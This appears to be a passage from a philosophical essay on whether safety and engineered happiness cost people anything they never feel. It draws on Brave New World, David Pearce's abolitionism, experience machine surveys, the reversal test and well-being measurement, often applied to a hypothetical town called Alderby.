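Huxley removes far more from the society in *Brave New World*. John, called the Savage, grew up on a reservation in New Mexico with a volume of Shakespeare. He comes to London, hates it, and argues with Mustapha Mond, one of the ten Controllers who run the world.

In the first part of the argument in *Brave New World*, Mond concedes that beauty and truth are real goods that the World State has given up in exchange for happiness. He agrees that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", which are films that the audience can feel, but says nobody in a stable society could write a tragedy or understand one. He also restricts science, because any discovery might disrupt that stability. Mond was once a physicist, and the authorities made him choose between continuing his research in exile on an island and a career in government. He chose government, and he sometimes regrets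 giving up science.

Mond accepts that the World State has lost *Othello*, but he thinks it has lost only the need for religion and heroism. He reads aloud from the French philosopher Maine de Biran, who wrote that religious feeling makes up for what people lose as they age. Since the World State keeps its citizens young until they die, Mond says, "there aren't any losses for us to compensate", and religion is superfluous. He considers heroism a symptom of political inefficiency, because people need heroes only when something has gone wrong. He makes the same point about tears and patience.

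The Savage's best argument in Huxley's novel is about Edmund, the villain of *King Lear*, who dies of a wound he deserves. Mond says that a modern Edmund would be sitting in a soft chair with his arm round a girl. The Savage asks whether that Edmund hasn't been punished just as heavily, because his pleasures have degraded him. Mond replies, "Degrade him from what position?" Edmund is a perfect citizen by the World State's standards, and the Savage can call him degraded only by using another standard. The Savage answers by quoting *Troilus and Cressida* to argue that a thing's value doesn't depend only on who prizes it.

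Neither Mond nor the Savage argues for his view of value. Mond insists that people must stick to one set of postulates, but he doesn't do so himself. When he admits that *Othello* is better than the feelies, he isn't judging by comfort or stability. If he can judge a play by some other standard, the Savage can judge a life that way too.

They then turn to danger. The World State requires everyone to have a monthly treatment called Violent Passion Surrogate, which floods the body with adrenalin and reproduces the physical effects of fear and rage. The Savage says that he likes the inconveniences. His objection is in part the same as in the case of Molly and Polly, since he wants real danger and not only the sensation of it. But the treatment wouldn't feel much like defending someone he loved, so he could also object that it is a poor substitute.

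In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, Mond tells the Savage that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, along with the right to be old, impotent, hungry, lousy and tortured, and to have syphilis, cancer and typhoid. The Savage answers that he claims all of these rights.

In *Brave New World*, John shouldn't have accepted typhoid as part of the bargain for *Othello*. Wanting the play doesn't commit anyone to wanting the disease, just as reopening a quarry pool wouldn't commit Alderby to bringing back its old roads. Having a right to be unhappy also doesn't give anyone a reason to be. Someone can think people should be free to refuse the World State's drug without thinking they would be better off refusing it.

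### Pearce's case for engineered happiness

The British philosopher David Pearce wants people to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in every creature that can feel. He thinks *Brave New World* has held this project back because people cite the novel whenever anyone proposes ending suffering. He first posted his essay replying to the novel on his website in 2000, and it appears in his collection *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (Pearce, 2017).

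Pearce argues that in *Brave New World*, "Huxley endows his 'ideal' society with features calculated to alienate his audience." For one, its people aren't especially happy. Bernard Marx, a misfit from the top caste, is lonely and resentful. Carers condition toddlers with electric shocks. The drug *soma* is closer to a tranquilliser than to anything that would enrich a life. People build up a tolerance to it, and the Savage's mother dies of an overdose. Pearce also notes that almost every page is full of negative vocabulary, so the reader feels the distress that the World State claims to have abolished.

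His own proposal is to raise people's default mood, mainly by changing their genes. They would still have better and worse days, and could still learn from the difference. In an interview with Raal (2025), *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, he puts present human experience on a scale from −10 to +10 and imagines people whose scale runs from +70 to +100. A bad day at +70 would be far better than anyone's best day now. He also rejects the claim that people need misery to appreciate happiness. He argues that people with lifelong depression know they are suffering even without happy periods to compare it with, and that anyone who wants contrast could have it between pleasure and greater pleasure.

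Pearce also expects happier people to explore more and be less likely to get stuck, because improving dopamine function "broadens the range of stimuli an organism finds rewarding". He cites the small minority of people psychiatrists call hyperthymic, who are nearly always very happy and tend to be energetic, productive and creative. He thinks better drugs or genes could make people kinder and help them do what they already think is right but lack the willpower to do. He also thinks happier people would be harder to control, because rats and monkeys on some antidepressants become less submissive. He admits that this evidence isn't decisive and that nobody has done properly controlled studies in humans.

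This part of Pearce's case depends on facts that nobody knows yet. Hyperthymic people may do well partly because they live among others who worry on their behalf, and a whole population of them might behave differently. But his point about the novel requires only that deep, curious, affectionate happiness be possible. If it is, the shallowness of *soma* is not an argument against happiness.

Pearce argues that if people became biologically incapable of unpleasant experience, the idea of something "going wrong" would hardly apply to them, because we get that idea from such experience. He thinks that "'ill-effects' from which no one ever suffers are ontological flights of fancy", though readers may imagine a blissful world without great art, spirituality or personal growth and call it a dystopia.

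"Suffers" here can mean either feeling pain or being worse off, as when a business suffers from a change in the law. In the second sense, Pearce's claim is close to the sceptic's Slogan and leaves open what makes people worse off. The claim is much stronger if "suffers" means feeling pain, and it is then probably false, even by Pearce's own standards. Someone whose happiness is at 70 when it could have been at 95 never feels pain, but she has missed a great deal of happiness.

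Pearce makes this sort of judgement himself. He describes the World State as stuck in a "severely sub-optimal state", with inhabitants too contented to get out of it. They don't notice this loss, but he is right to count it. As a negative utilitarian, who gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, he could reply that missing out on bliss is much less urgent than being in pain. This is reasonable, but the loss would still be real, even if less important.

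Pearce also asks us to imagine finding an alien civilisation that abolished suffering long ago and whose members are brilliant, healthy and blissful. He thinks hardly anyone would urge them to bring back disease and grief, and he blames status quo bias for the opposition to his project. He is probably right about what people would say to the aliens. But people could refuse simply because it is awful to inflict pain on someone who has none, and still think the aliens lacked something. Pearce's example is also as slanted as Huxley's novel, because he makes the aliens superintelligent as well as happy.

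### Replies to Pearce

Charles McCormick starts one of the more detailed answers, *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, with who would get the new technology. Doctors and drug companies provide it first to people who can pay, and it usually reaches everyone else only once something better has replaced it. Parents who could design their children might also choose whatever looks their society favours. These are serious worries about the transition to Pearce's world, but they don't show that anything would be missing once everyone lived there.

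McCormick recognizes this, and grants for the sake of argument that the technology works, that everybody has it and that nobody uses it to preserve the social order. He still objects that manufacturing human beings devalues them, because it treats people as bodies to adjust and neglects a "divine" side of human nature that nobody can quantify or logically defend. This will persuade people who already believe in such a side, but he doesn't explain to anyone else what the manufactured people would be missing.

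McCormick's argument about discontent is better. Unhappy people have often led social change, because they were the ones who felt an injustice. He also thinks that empathy requires some experience of hardship. If everyone were blissful, people might stop noticing when the world needed changing, or retreat into private virtual worlds, which Pearce himself expects to be irresistible. McCormick asks Pearce to rule this out.

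Pearce can answer that a fall in happiness from 95 to 75 would send the same signal as misery does now. Perhaps it would, since people already leave pleasant jobs for better ones. But a person at 75 has little reason to take risks for a stranger, and nobody knows whether she would. If she didn't, the victims of the injustice would be worse off, so even a hedonist should take the objection seriously.

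Pearce dismisses our unease about happy dystopias on the ground that unenriched minds corrupt whatever they try to express. McCormick also asks how Pearce's own mind escaped this corruption. If unenriched minds can't judge a blissful world, their praise of it is as unreliable as their disgust.

HedWeb's *Objections*, another page on Pearce's site, raises a related problem for people who would rather wait until we are wiser. We may become wise enough to understand such a change only after we have made it. That is a fair point against waiting for certainty, but it is also a reason to start with small changes that people can undo.

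### What is left when the abuses are gone

McCormick's method also works on the novel itself. Take away caste, conditioning and censorship, and see what there is to object to.

In *Brave New World*, the state stunts embryos to produce workers for dull jobs. Mond says a society without castes is impossible, and his evidence is an experiment on Cyprus. The Controllers settled the island with 22,000 people from the top caste, the Alphas, who schemed to avoid the low-grade work. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, and 19,000 of them died. But machines could have done the chores they fought over. Mond admits that his government has thousands of plans for labour-saving devices and declines to use them. He says that when Ireland tried a four-hour day, people became restless and took more *soma*. Huxley invented both experiments, so they show only what he found plausible.

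A version of *Brave New World*'s society without conditioning would not give toddlers electric shocks to make them hate books, or play them slogans while they sleep. Some of those children would grow up wanting solitude, marriage or difficult work. In the novel, nobody can trust the citizens' satisfaction, because the state trained them to feel it. Equal satisfaction among people raised in ordinary ways would be much better evidence that their lives suited them.

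Without censorship, the libraries lend *Othello*, scientists study what they like, and the islands are only islands.

Citizens of this reformed World State would still have good health, cheap entertainment, casual sex and *soma*. Many would probably want more. But suppose most of them read Shakespeare, tried marriage and then went back to the feelies. A critic could call their lives shallow, and Pearce would agree. Anyone who values richer experience can regret that loss without believing in losses that don't affect anyone's experience. The remedy is to improve *soma* and the feelies, so suppose the citizens do that too.

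Death bothers critics most at this point. In *Brave New World*, children eat sweets while they watch people die in hospital, and nobody mourns. Pearce accepts that someone who said he wouldn't let your death spoil his day would not seem much of a friend. Suppose Marta lives in the improved version of this society and her husband dies. She loved him and thinks about him constantly, and her mood drops from 95 to 75 for a year, but she never feels anything we would recognise as pain.

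Pearce could say that this is grief, since it responds to the death and lasts as long as ours does. Others will think that part of loving someone is being open to real pain at losing them, and that Marta's love is therefore different and lesser. The experience requirement can't settle this, because the two kinds of grief feel different. I don't expect argument to settle it quickly either. Those who think Marta's love is lesser have to explain why pain that fits the facts is also good for the person who feels it, and few people would want a widow to feel more pain because she seemed to feel too little.

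This objection applies only to a society that has eliminated all painful feeling, and it has little to do with the novel's exiles and brain-damaged workers. It doesn't apply to Alderby, which has reduced accidents, illness and depression but where widows still cry at funerals.

### Why vividness is weak evidence

Most readers remember Huxley's World State far more clearly than any argument about it. Their strong reaction may not be good evidence that its people have lost something, because a good novelist can make almost anything seem terrible. In a 1932 review, Strong observed that Huxley was disgusted with the world of his own day, imagined a scientifically perfect one, and found it equally unpleasant. Readers who share his disgust may therefore have learned more about his temperament than about safety.

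Stories are also biased against contentment. Mond says that being contented has "none of the glamour of a good fight against misfortune". Readers can enjoy the Savage's courage and poetry without enduring his hardships. A quiet life may be dull to read about even if it is delightful to live, so the dullness of a fictional utopia is weak evidence of what its inhabitants feel.

Vividness also depends on what a writer chooses to describe. A teenager diving into a quarry is easier to dramatize than a fall in the death rate. But someone could write an equally powerful novel about the mother of one of the sixteen people who would otherwise have died in Alderby that year. Its readers would want a railing on every wall, and they would have no better evidence for their view than readers of *Brave New World* have for theirs.

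## Experiments on whether the sense of loss can be trusted

An experimenter can give different people slightly different versions of a story and count how many answers change, whereas most readers of a novel see only one version of its imagined society. Philosophers have run such experiments mainly with Nozick's experience machine. Like Alderby, the machine offers people a life that would score better on almost any survey, and many of them still feel they would lose something by accepting.

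### The argument from the machine

Nozick described the machine twice. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a person floats in a tank while scientists stimulate her brain to produce experiences she has chosen from a library. Every two years she comes out briefly and chooses again. In *The Examined Life* (1989), she goes in for the rest of her life and forgets that she did. Friendly beings from another galaxy supply machines to anyone who wants one, so she needn't stay behind to help other people.

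The later version removes some poor reasons for refusing, including one that a hedonist could have. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when the philosopher Dan Weijers tested the 1974 story, 9% of those who refused said, in effect, that coming out every two years would be depressing.

Many philosophers have treated the machine as a decisive objection to hedonism. The argument is most convincing as an inference to the best explanation:

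1. Most people would refuse to plug in.
2. They would refuse because contact with reality matters to them for its own sake, as part of their own good.
3. The best explanation of why it matters to so many people is that it really is good for them.

Surveys can test whether most people would refuse, and experiments that vary the story can test why. If people refuse for some reason other than valuing reality, their refusals don't support the idea that reality is good for them.

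### Why people refuse

*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2014) reports a survey of four classes of first-year students, two in philosophy and two in marketing, conducted in August 2012. Each student read one of seven stories, chose an answer and briefly explained it. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 story, 66 (84%) refused the experience machine. The philosophy and marketing students did not differ significantly.

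Their reasons for refusing were less convincing. About 34% of those who refused had rejected part of the story, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Weijers classed another 10% as adding to it, such as by imagining a frightening atmosphere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that some of these students had only called the machine unnatural, which is close to Nozick's own reason for refusing. Others in the study mentioned their responsibilities to other people, although the story told them to set those aside.

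These faults don't explain the whole result. If we throw out every refusal in both of Weijers's groups, and assume the groups don't overlap, about 37 of the 66 refusals remain. Another 13 students accepted the machine, so 37 of the remaining 50 students, or 74%, still refused. This calculation favours the hedonist, because it doesn't examine why the 13 accepted. But people often don't know why they made a choice, and a student who wrote "it isn't real" may have had a different motive.

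Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared Nozick's machine with less outlandish offers. In their shorter version of his story, 29% of people accepted the machine. When they replaced it with a pill that produced pleasant experiences, 53% accepted, and 89% were willing to take a pill that improved their general functioning. People evidently don't object to every artificial improvement. The encyclopedia argues that the experience pill is a different thought experiment, because someone who takes it gives up feelings that suit her situation but still sees the world as it is.

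That makes the pill a better model of Alderby than the machine. Apart from the hired audiences, nobody in Alderby is under an illusion about the town. If its residents have lost something, it is more likely a way of feeling or acting than contact with reality. Hindriks and Douven's participants were almost evenly divided on that kind of question.

### When people are already inside

In *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, Weijers (2013) argues that status quo bias explains most refusals better than a concern for reality does. Psychologists have found that people care roughly twice as much about avoiding a loss as about making an equal gain. In one experiment he describes, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey, then offered to swap it for the other. Only about 10% accepted.

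A study of electricity customers involved a choice closer to a decision about public safety. Some customers had a reliable but expensive supply, and others had a cheaper one that failed more often. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability, and told them which one they already had. About 60% of each group preferred their own, and only 6% of each wanted what the other group had. Weijers allows that such results may have other explanations, but status quo bias is reasonably well established. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the decision problems from the research that first demonstrated the bias, and found it again in three.

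An invented example shows how this could distort opinion in Alderby. Suppose the quarry pool is worth 6 units of enjoyment to a typical resident and the heated pool is worth 8, but everyone counts a loss double. Before the change, a resident sees a gain of 8 and a loss of 12, so she opposes it. Thirty years later, her grandson sees a gain of 6 and a loss of 16, so he opposes changing back. Both would still object if the quarry pool were worth 8 and the heated pool 6. Unless one pool is worth more than twice as much as the other, their opposition doesn't show which is better.

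Felipe De Brigard (2010) looked for this pattern by reversing Nozick's story. A stranger tells you that, because of a mistake, you have spent your whole life in an experience machine. You can stay and forget the conversation, or return to your real life. The Chronicle of Higher Education gives the results for his three original versions, which had 24 students in each group, and Weijers gives the result for a later one.

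| What students learned about their real life | Chose to leave the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They are in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |
| Only that it is nothing like the life they have known (later version) | 41% |

Writers often quote the 13% on its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, presents it as the result of reversing the machine and doesn't mention the prison. But someone who values reality could prefer a pleasant illusion to a prison cell, so the other versions, in which between 41% and 54% chose reality, are more informative.

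These results still count against Nozick's explanation. If people cared more about reality than about pleasure, we would not expect half of them to turn down a real and luxurious life in Monaco. But the groups were very small. The difference between 54% and 50% is a single student, and a result of 54% from 24 people has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

The reversal also makes status quo bias favour the machine rather than removing the bias. Suppose, for illustration, that Weijers's students and De Brigard's were alike, and that the bias was equally strong in both directions. About 84% chose reality when they already had it and 54% when they didn't, so without the bias about 69% would choose it, halfway between the two. So finding a bias doesn't show that most people would want the machine without it.

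De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends the status quo bias explanation, and also suggests that people may be averse to risk. It is not obviously irrational to refuse to gamble a decent life on a strange machine. In Alderby, however, the same caution would favour the council, since a cautious resident would be slow to reopen a quarry where people used to drown.

### Losing other people

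Basil Smith (2011) raised a different objection to De Brigard's experiment. A person who leaves the machine loses everyone she knows and has to start again among strangers, so she may stay because of her relationships, whatever she thinks about reality or the status quo. Smith tested people in two countries, not all of them students, and stressed that leaving would mean starting a new life. In his version 71% stayed, compared with 59% in the most similar of De Brigard's versions. Weijers accepts that concern for relationships may have exaggerated the apparent status quo bias, though he thinks some of the bias was genuine.

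Weijers (2018) later examined relationships directly in *Experience Machine Experiments*. Of 140 American adults he recruited online, 42% thought it would be best for them to accept a place in a machine. Another 101 people read the same story with the added detail that all their friends and relatives had already entered machines of their own and would never be in contact again. In this group, 68% favoured accepting.

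Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality roughly half as valuable, because the share of people who would stay out fell from 58% to 32%. But the number of people who choose something doesn't measure how much they value it. Perhaps everyone values reality a little and many people value their friends a great deal. The survey does support the suspicion that the judgement about Molly and Polly, the twins whose lives felt identical, depends mostly on love and friendship.

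In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp imagines an experience machine that people share. They meet in a single virtual world, where they make their own choices, form friendships and can climb a virtual Kilimanjaro that takes as much planning and skill as the real one. Crisp finds it hard to see why it should matter to their well-being that the world is virtual. He thinks the important question is which goods besides pleasure improve a life, and that the experience machine has distracted philosophers from it.

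On this view, Tom has a better complaint than someone who merely finds Alderby artificial. The heated pool is artificial, but people really swim and meet their friends there. Tom's hired listeners only appear to give him something he wants from other people. Crisp's machine could preserve a genuine audience, but Alderby's council has replaced part of Tom's.

### Choosing for Boris

Weijers also tried to write a story in which neither answer would preserve the status quo. A stranger named Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. He must now choose either the machine or reality permanently, and he will forget having chosen. Participants had to say which choice would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else.

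About 55% of the 77 students who read this story chose the machine. In an earlier trial, 60% of 124 students chose it, but their version said that people in the machine made real decisions, while the later one said only that they seemed to. With 77 answers, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a small majority for either option. Weijers concludes that the story provides no strong evidence for or against theories that only mental states matter to well-being.

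The gap between this result and the result for Nozick's story is about 40 percentage points. Weijers breaks it down by comparing the intermediate stories. Removing irrelevant details accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality for another 12. Status quo bias most directly explains the last 12 points, though choosing for a stranger may also reduce the bias. By these figures, the bias explains only part of why people refuse the machine.

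Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out a problem with the story. Life in the machine is much more enjoyable than Boris's real life, so someone who thinks reality is good for people could still choose the machine for him if she thinks that much extra pleasure outweighs it. This view, which Rowland calls pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, also explains why De Brigard's students were less willing to leave the machine for a life in prison than for one in Monaco.

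He therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three of them (90%) thought Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or believed that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this study is seriously flawed because Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. Rowland replies that he asked everyone to explain their choice. Only one of the 73 said that it made no difference, and most said that reality mattered in itself. He adds that people who thought the lives equally good should have been as likely to choose the machine as the other life, but hardly anyone chose it.

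He answers most of the objection but overlooks the freebie problem. People who think the two lives are probably equal still have a reason to choose the real one, so they wouldn't divide evenly between the boxes. A better survey would have people rate how good each life was from 0 to 100, and allow equal ratings.

Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that people answer these stories by weighing pay-offs and trade-offs, and that their answers don't directly express what they think is good for a person. He also notes that the earlier experiments didn't let people say that they didn't know or that the choice was difficult. His account fits the results well, since people were divided when the machine offered far more pleasure, but nearly all of them chose reality when it offered no more.

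The same distinction matters when Alderby consults its residents. If the council asks them to choose between the present town and the old one, most may choose the present one because far fewer people die there. Their choice would show that they thought the change worthwhile, but not whether they had lost anything. To find out whether they thought something was missing, the council would have to ask them to choose between two equally safe towns.

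### Whether philosophers judge any better

Guido Löhr (2018) tested whether the results of these experiments are due merely to confusion among people who have never studied philosophy, as a defender of Nozick might say. He gave several versions of the machine to philosophers and lay people, and the philosophers were only slightly more consistent from one version to the next. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the lay people had ignored part of the story or added something to it, including one philosopher who explained that his girlfriend would be sad.

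Training doesn't seem to protect philosophers from other influences either. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) describes an experiment in which positive or negative wording changed how far both moral philosophers and lay people agreed with moral claims. The effect was somewhat larger for lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, 77% of respondents said they would not enter the experience machine, and 13% said they would. Weijers's first-year students gave similar answers. The philosophers' agreement is less impressive than if they had reached their answer independently, because most of them learned about the machine from teachers and textbooks that presented it as a refutation of hedonism. The question also asked what they would do, so some may have been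 thinking about their children.

Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and Well-Being*, tested whether people think well-being depends only on a person's state of mind, without asking them to imagine a machine. They varied what imagined people felt and what their circumstances were really like. Participants' use of every expression tested, including "happy", "doing well" and "good life", depended much more on feelings than on circumstances. But circumstances had a substantial effect on whether participants said that someone was doing well or had a good life. For about two thirds of participants, circumstances had no effect on whether they called someone happy.

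Most of these participants would probably call Tom happy, but some would still hesitate to say that his life was as good as it would be with a genuine audience. This suggests that the sceptic about unfelt losses uses "well-being" more narrowly than many people do. She can reply that ordinary usage is confused, and Weijers's experience gives her some support. He finds that people confidently answer a general question about whether an event that never affects them can make their lives go worse, then often contradict themselves when he asks about someone who is insulted behind her back and never feels any effect.

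### The reversal test in Alderby

Almost all these studies concern a single life. In one exception, Kelly Inglis (2021) described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides constant pure pleasure but no virtual world. She asked students at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve, and only 5.3% said yes. But her future lacks almost everything besides pleasure, including friends, thoughts and things to look at. The students might have rejected it because the pleasure seemed disgusting or dull, so the result is very little evidence of how people would judge a safe town with concerts.

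Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord designed a method for judging changes to whole populations in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Their main example is a proposal to raise people's intelligence, but the method can apply to anything that comes in degrees:

1. Find a quantity that someone thinks it would be bad to increase.
2. Ask her whether it would be good to decrease it.
3. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is committed to saying that the present amount is about right.
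4. Ask her to explain why. If the amount is the result of causes that had nothing to do with finding the best one, it would be a remarkable coincidence.
5. If she has no good explanation, suspect status quo bias.

Several explanations can be valid. The burden of making a change may outweigh the improvement, or the change may carry unknown risks. Evolution may already have brought a trait near its best level. People may also have reasons to care about themselves as they are, rather than about whoever would exist after the change.

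In Alderby, the rate of fatal injury is now 11 per 100,000 residents a year. Suppose Marta opposes the council's plan to reduce it to 5 because she thinks the town has lost enough already. The test is to ask her whether she would like the rate to rise to 20, which would mean three or four more deaths a year among the town's 40,000 people. The idea horrifies her, so she has to explain why 11 is about right. She can't appeal to the council's wisdom, because the council was aiming for the lowest rate, not the best one.

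Yet Marta may reasonably answer that she wants the ledge above the quarry pool, not more deaths, and that the number on the dashboard is too crude to reflect this. The test works better when applied to a particular precaution. Suppose reopening the quarry would cause one death every ten years, raising the town's rate from 11 to 11.25. If Marta would accept that risk for herself and her children, her regret passes the test, because she is willing to change the status quo to get back what she misses.

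If a resident refuses more danger, the most likely explanation may be that she prefers what she is used to, but she could also think that summers at the quarry were wonderful and still not worth a teenager's life. So asking residents whether they would accept more danger tests how they rank the two towns, and a refusal doesn't settle whether they have lost anything.

Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, which makes it harder to object to a change because of the burden or risk of making it. They imagine that a chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and that doctors can prevent this with a treatment that raises it by the same amount. Later the chemical disappears, so people will become more intelligent than before unless someone undoes the treatment. If we wouldn't undo it, we should wonder why we opposed raising intelligence originally.

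In a similar case for Alderby, traffic by the harbour becomes more dangerous, and the council builds an underpass to keep the number of accidents steady. A new bypass then takes the traffic away, making the harbour safer than it ever was. Surely no one would demolish the underpass to bring the accidents back, so anyone who originally objected to fewer road deaths was probably just objecting to change.

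Now suppose the quarry water becomes unusually cold, so the council closes the highest ledge to keep the number of drownings steady. A few years later the water warms again. Many residents would want the ledge reopened, even though keeping it closed would make the quarry safer than it used to be. If so, they aren't merely attached to the current arrangement, because the ledge is currently closed. The double reversal can therefore distinguish losses that people would work to undo from changes that they only disliked at the time. It can't rule out a preference for an older status quo, though, so it would help to ask people who moved to Alderby after the ledge closed.

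### Reasons to keep what exists

The reversal test assumes that a preference for the present arrangement needs a special explanation. G. A. Cohen rejects this for some valuable things. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he argues that we have reason to cherish a particular valuable thing, and not only the amount of value it contains. Someone who would replace every good thing with a slightly better one treats things as mere containers for value. A person who loves her old dog, for example, would not exchange him for a slightly more affectionate one.

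If Cohen is right, people can refuse to exchange one thing for another without being irrational, even if they would also have refused the opposite exchange. Cohen doesn't think the reason to keep a valuable thing always outweighs other reasons. It could hardly have justified allowing sixteen deaths a year to continue, and it doesn't protect things that have no value, such as an old, unjust law.

Cohen's argument also has limits as a defence of nostalgia. It applies to particular things that people cherish, not to levels of risk such as 52 deaths per 100,000. It is also a reason to keep what exists, and the boatyard no longer exists. A new yard with new owners would not be the thing that people had reason to keep. The heated pool has been there for thirty years, and Iris's generation learned to swim in it, so the argument now gives them a reason to protect it. The argument can support regret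 about what Alderby closed, but it doesn't support any plan to reopen it.

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Jacob Nebel argues that preferring the status quo can be fully rational. Some theories judge a preference only by the person's other attitudes, and Nebel thinks favouring what she already has can't plausibly be called irrational on such theories. Other theories require preferences to respond to real values. Nebel argues that on these theories, a preference for valuable things that already exist could be justified in the way Cohen suggests. If a status quo bias has to be unjustified, some of the preferences that psychologists call biases are not biases.

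This defence is more convincing for a person's own life and friends than for a mug that a researcher gave her five minutes ago. It may well show that refusing the experience machine is rational, but it doesn't support the argument against hedonism. If people refuse because they are loyal to the life they have, they are not refusing because reality is good for them, so the inference still fails at its second step.

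### The illusion of moral decline

Older residents might say that people in Alderby used to be kinder or more honest, rather than that they miss a particular place. Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert (2023) studied such beliefs in *The illusion of moral decline*. They collected 177 survey questions about moral change that Americans were asked between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of these questions, most people said that morality had declined. Mastroianni and Gilbert found similar beliefs in dozens of other countries.

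They then looked at 107 questions that had asked people in different years about behaviour at the time, such as whether others had treated them with respect the day before. If people had been getting worse for seventy years, the answers should have got worse too, but they hardly changed.

Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two ordinary mental habits produce the illusion of moral decline. People pay more attention to bad behaviour than to good, so the present looks bad. The emotional force of bad memories also fades faster than that of good ones, so the past looks better. This account predicts that people would see less decline among those they know personally and in the years before they were born, and further surveys supported both predictions.

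The study is a good reason to give little weight to general laments about Alderby. Suppose that before listening to any residents, you think there is a 50% chance that people there have become less kind. If 80% of older residents would complain whether or not it was true, a complaint from one of them should leave your estimate at 50%. If 90% would complain when it was true and 60% when it wasn't, a complaint should raise your estimate only to 60%, since 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. These percentages are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any complaint people would make whether or not it was true.

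The study concerns kindness, honesty and respect, so it is less relevant to most of the losses in question here. Alderby may have kept all three while losing excitement, craft or self-reliance. Marta's complaint that her evenings are flat is about her life now and doesn't depend on a rosy memory. Residents can tell that the boatyard has closed without relying on memory. Answers from different years are also hard to compare, because people's standards can change along with their behaviour. If everyone in Alderby became slightly colder, residents might come to call a curt nod respectful. Questions about specific events, such as whether a neighbour has helped you this month, are less prone to this problem than questions about whether neighbours are kind.

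### What a biased judgement is worth

None of this research shows that the sense of loss in Alderby is an illusion. An old man may love the quarry because he was nineteen there, and it may also have been the best place to swim. Discovering why he believes something can show that he would believe it whether or not it was true. In that case his belief isn't evidence for or against the claim, and we are left with whatever other evidence we had.

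The sceptic also has to apply the same standard to judgements that support her view. If familiarity explains why the old man prefers the quarry, it can equally explain why his granddaughter is content with the heated pool and can't imagine wanting anything else. Status quo bias makes people underrate what they have never had, and in a town that has been safe for thirty years, it now mostly favours the council's safety measures.

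People with opposite biases can sometimes provide better evidence than unbiased people, who are hard to find. Suppose some people grew up in Alderby and moved to a town that still has its quarry, while others moved the other way. Familiarity should bias the two groups in opposite directions. If both groups thought the same town had livelier summers, status quo bias wouldn't explain their agreement. People who move are an unusual sample, and some will be defending their decision to leave, but their agreement would be much stronger evidence than a petition from residents who had never lived anywhere else.

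## What well-being surveys record and what they miss

A survey reaches people who would never sign a petition, and a council can ask them all the same question every year. Alderby's council asks residents how satisfied they are with life, and the average answer has risen from 7.1 to 7.8 in thirty years. How much that rise shows depends on what people have in mind when they answer and what they are not asked.

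### The questions

Most well-being surveys cover people's judgements of their lives, their recent feelings or their sense of purpose.

| Subject | Typical question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Life evaluation | If the top of a ladder is the best possible life for you and the bottom is the worst, on which step do you stand? | 0 to 10 |
| Life satisfaction | "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" | 0 to 10 |
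| Recent emotion | Did you feel a lot of enjoyment, worry, sadness or stress yesterday? | Yes or no for each |
| Meaning | "Do you feel your life has an important purpose or meaning?" | Yes or no |

The ladder comes from the psychologist Hadley Cantril, and the World Happiness Report uses it to rank countries. People seem to answer it differently from the satisfaction question, although it looks like a longer version of the same question. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people think mainly about money and status when they place themselves on the ladder, and less about their relationships.

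Researchers compared the ladder and satisfaction questions with eleven others, on subjects such as health, friendship and purpose, using the answers of 197,036 people in the Global Flourishing Study, a yearly survey that began in 22 countries. In every country, satisfaction had the higher average correlation with the other answers. The gap was small in Israel (0.45 against 0.42) and larger in the Philippines (0.36 against 0.23). A town that grew richer and duller might therefore look better on the ladder than on the satisfaction question. But the ladder isn't simply a measure of money, because in 14 of the 22 countries people's financial worries were also more strongly linked to satisfaction than to the ladder.

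Researchers can miss a change in people's emotions if they report only the balance of good feelings over bad. Suppose Marta's good feelings used to average 8 out of 10 and her bad feelings 3, and now they average 5.5 and 0.5. The balance is 5 both times, although she feels much less of both, as patients with emotional blunting do. The council would notice the change if it published the two averages separately.

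### How researchers decide that a scale works

*Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron, 2016) describes construct validation, the procedure researchers usually use to test a questionnaire before relying on it. Researchers define what they want to measure, write questions about it and give them to hundreds of people. They then use factor analysis, which looks at which answers rise and fall together, to find out whether the questions measure one thing or several. Finally, they check whether the scores correlate with other things as expected.

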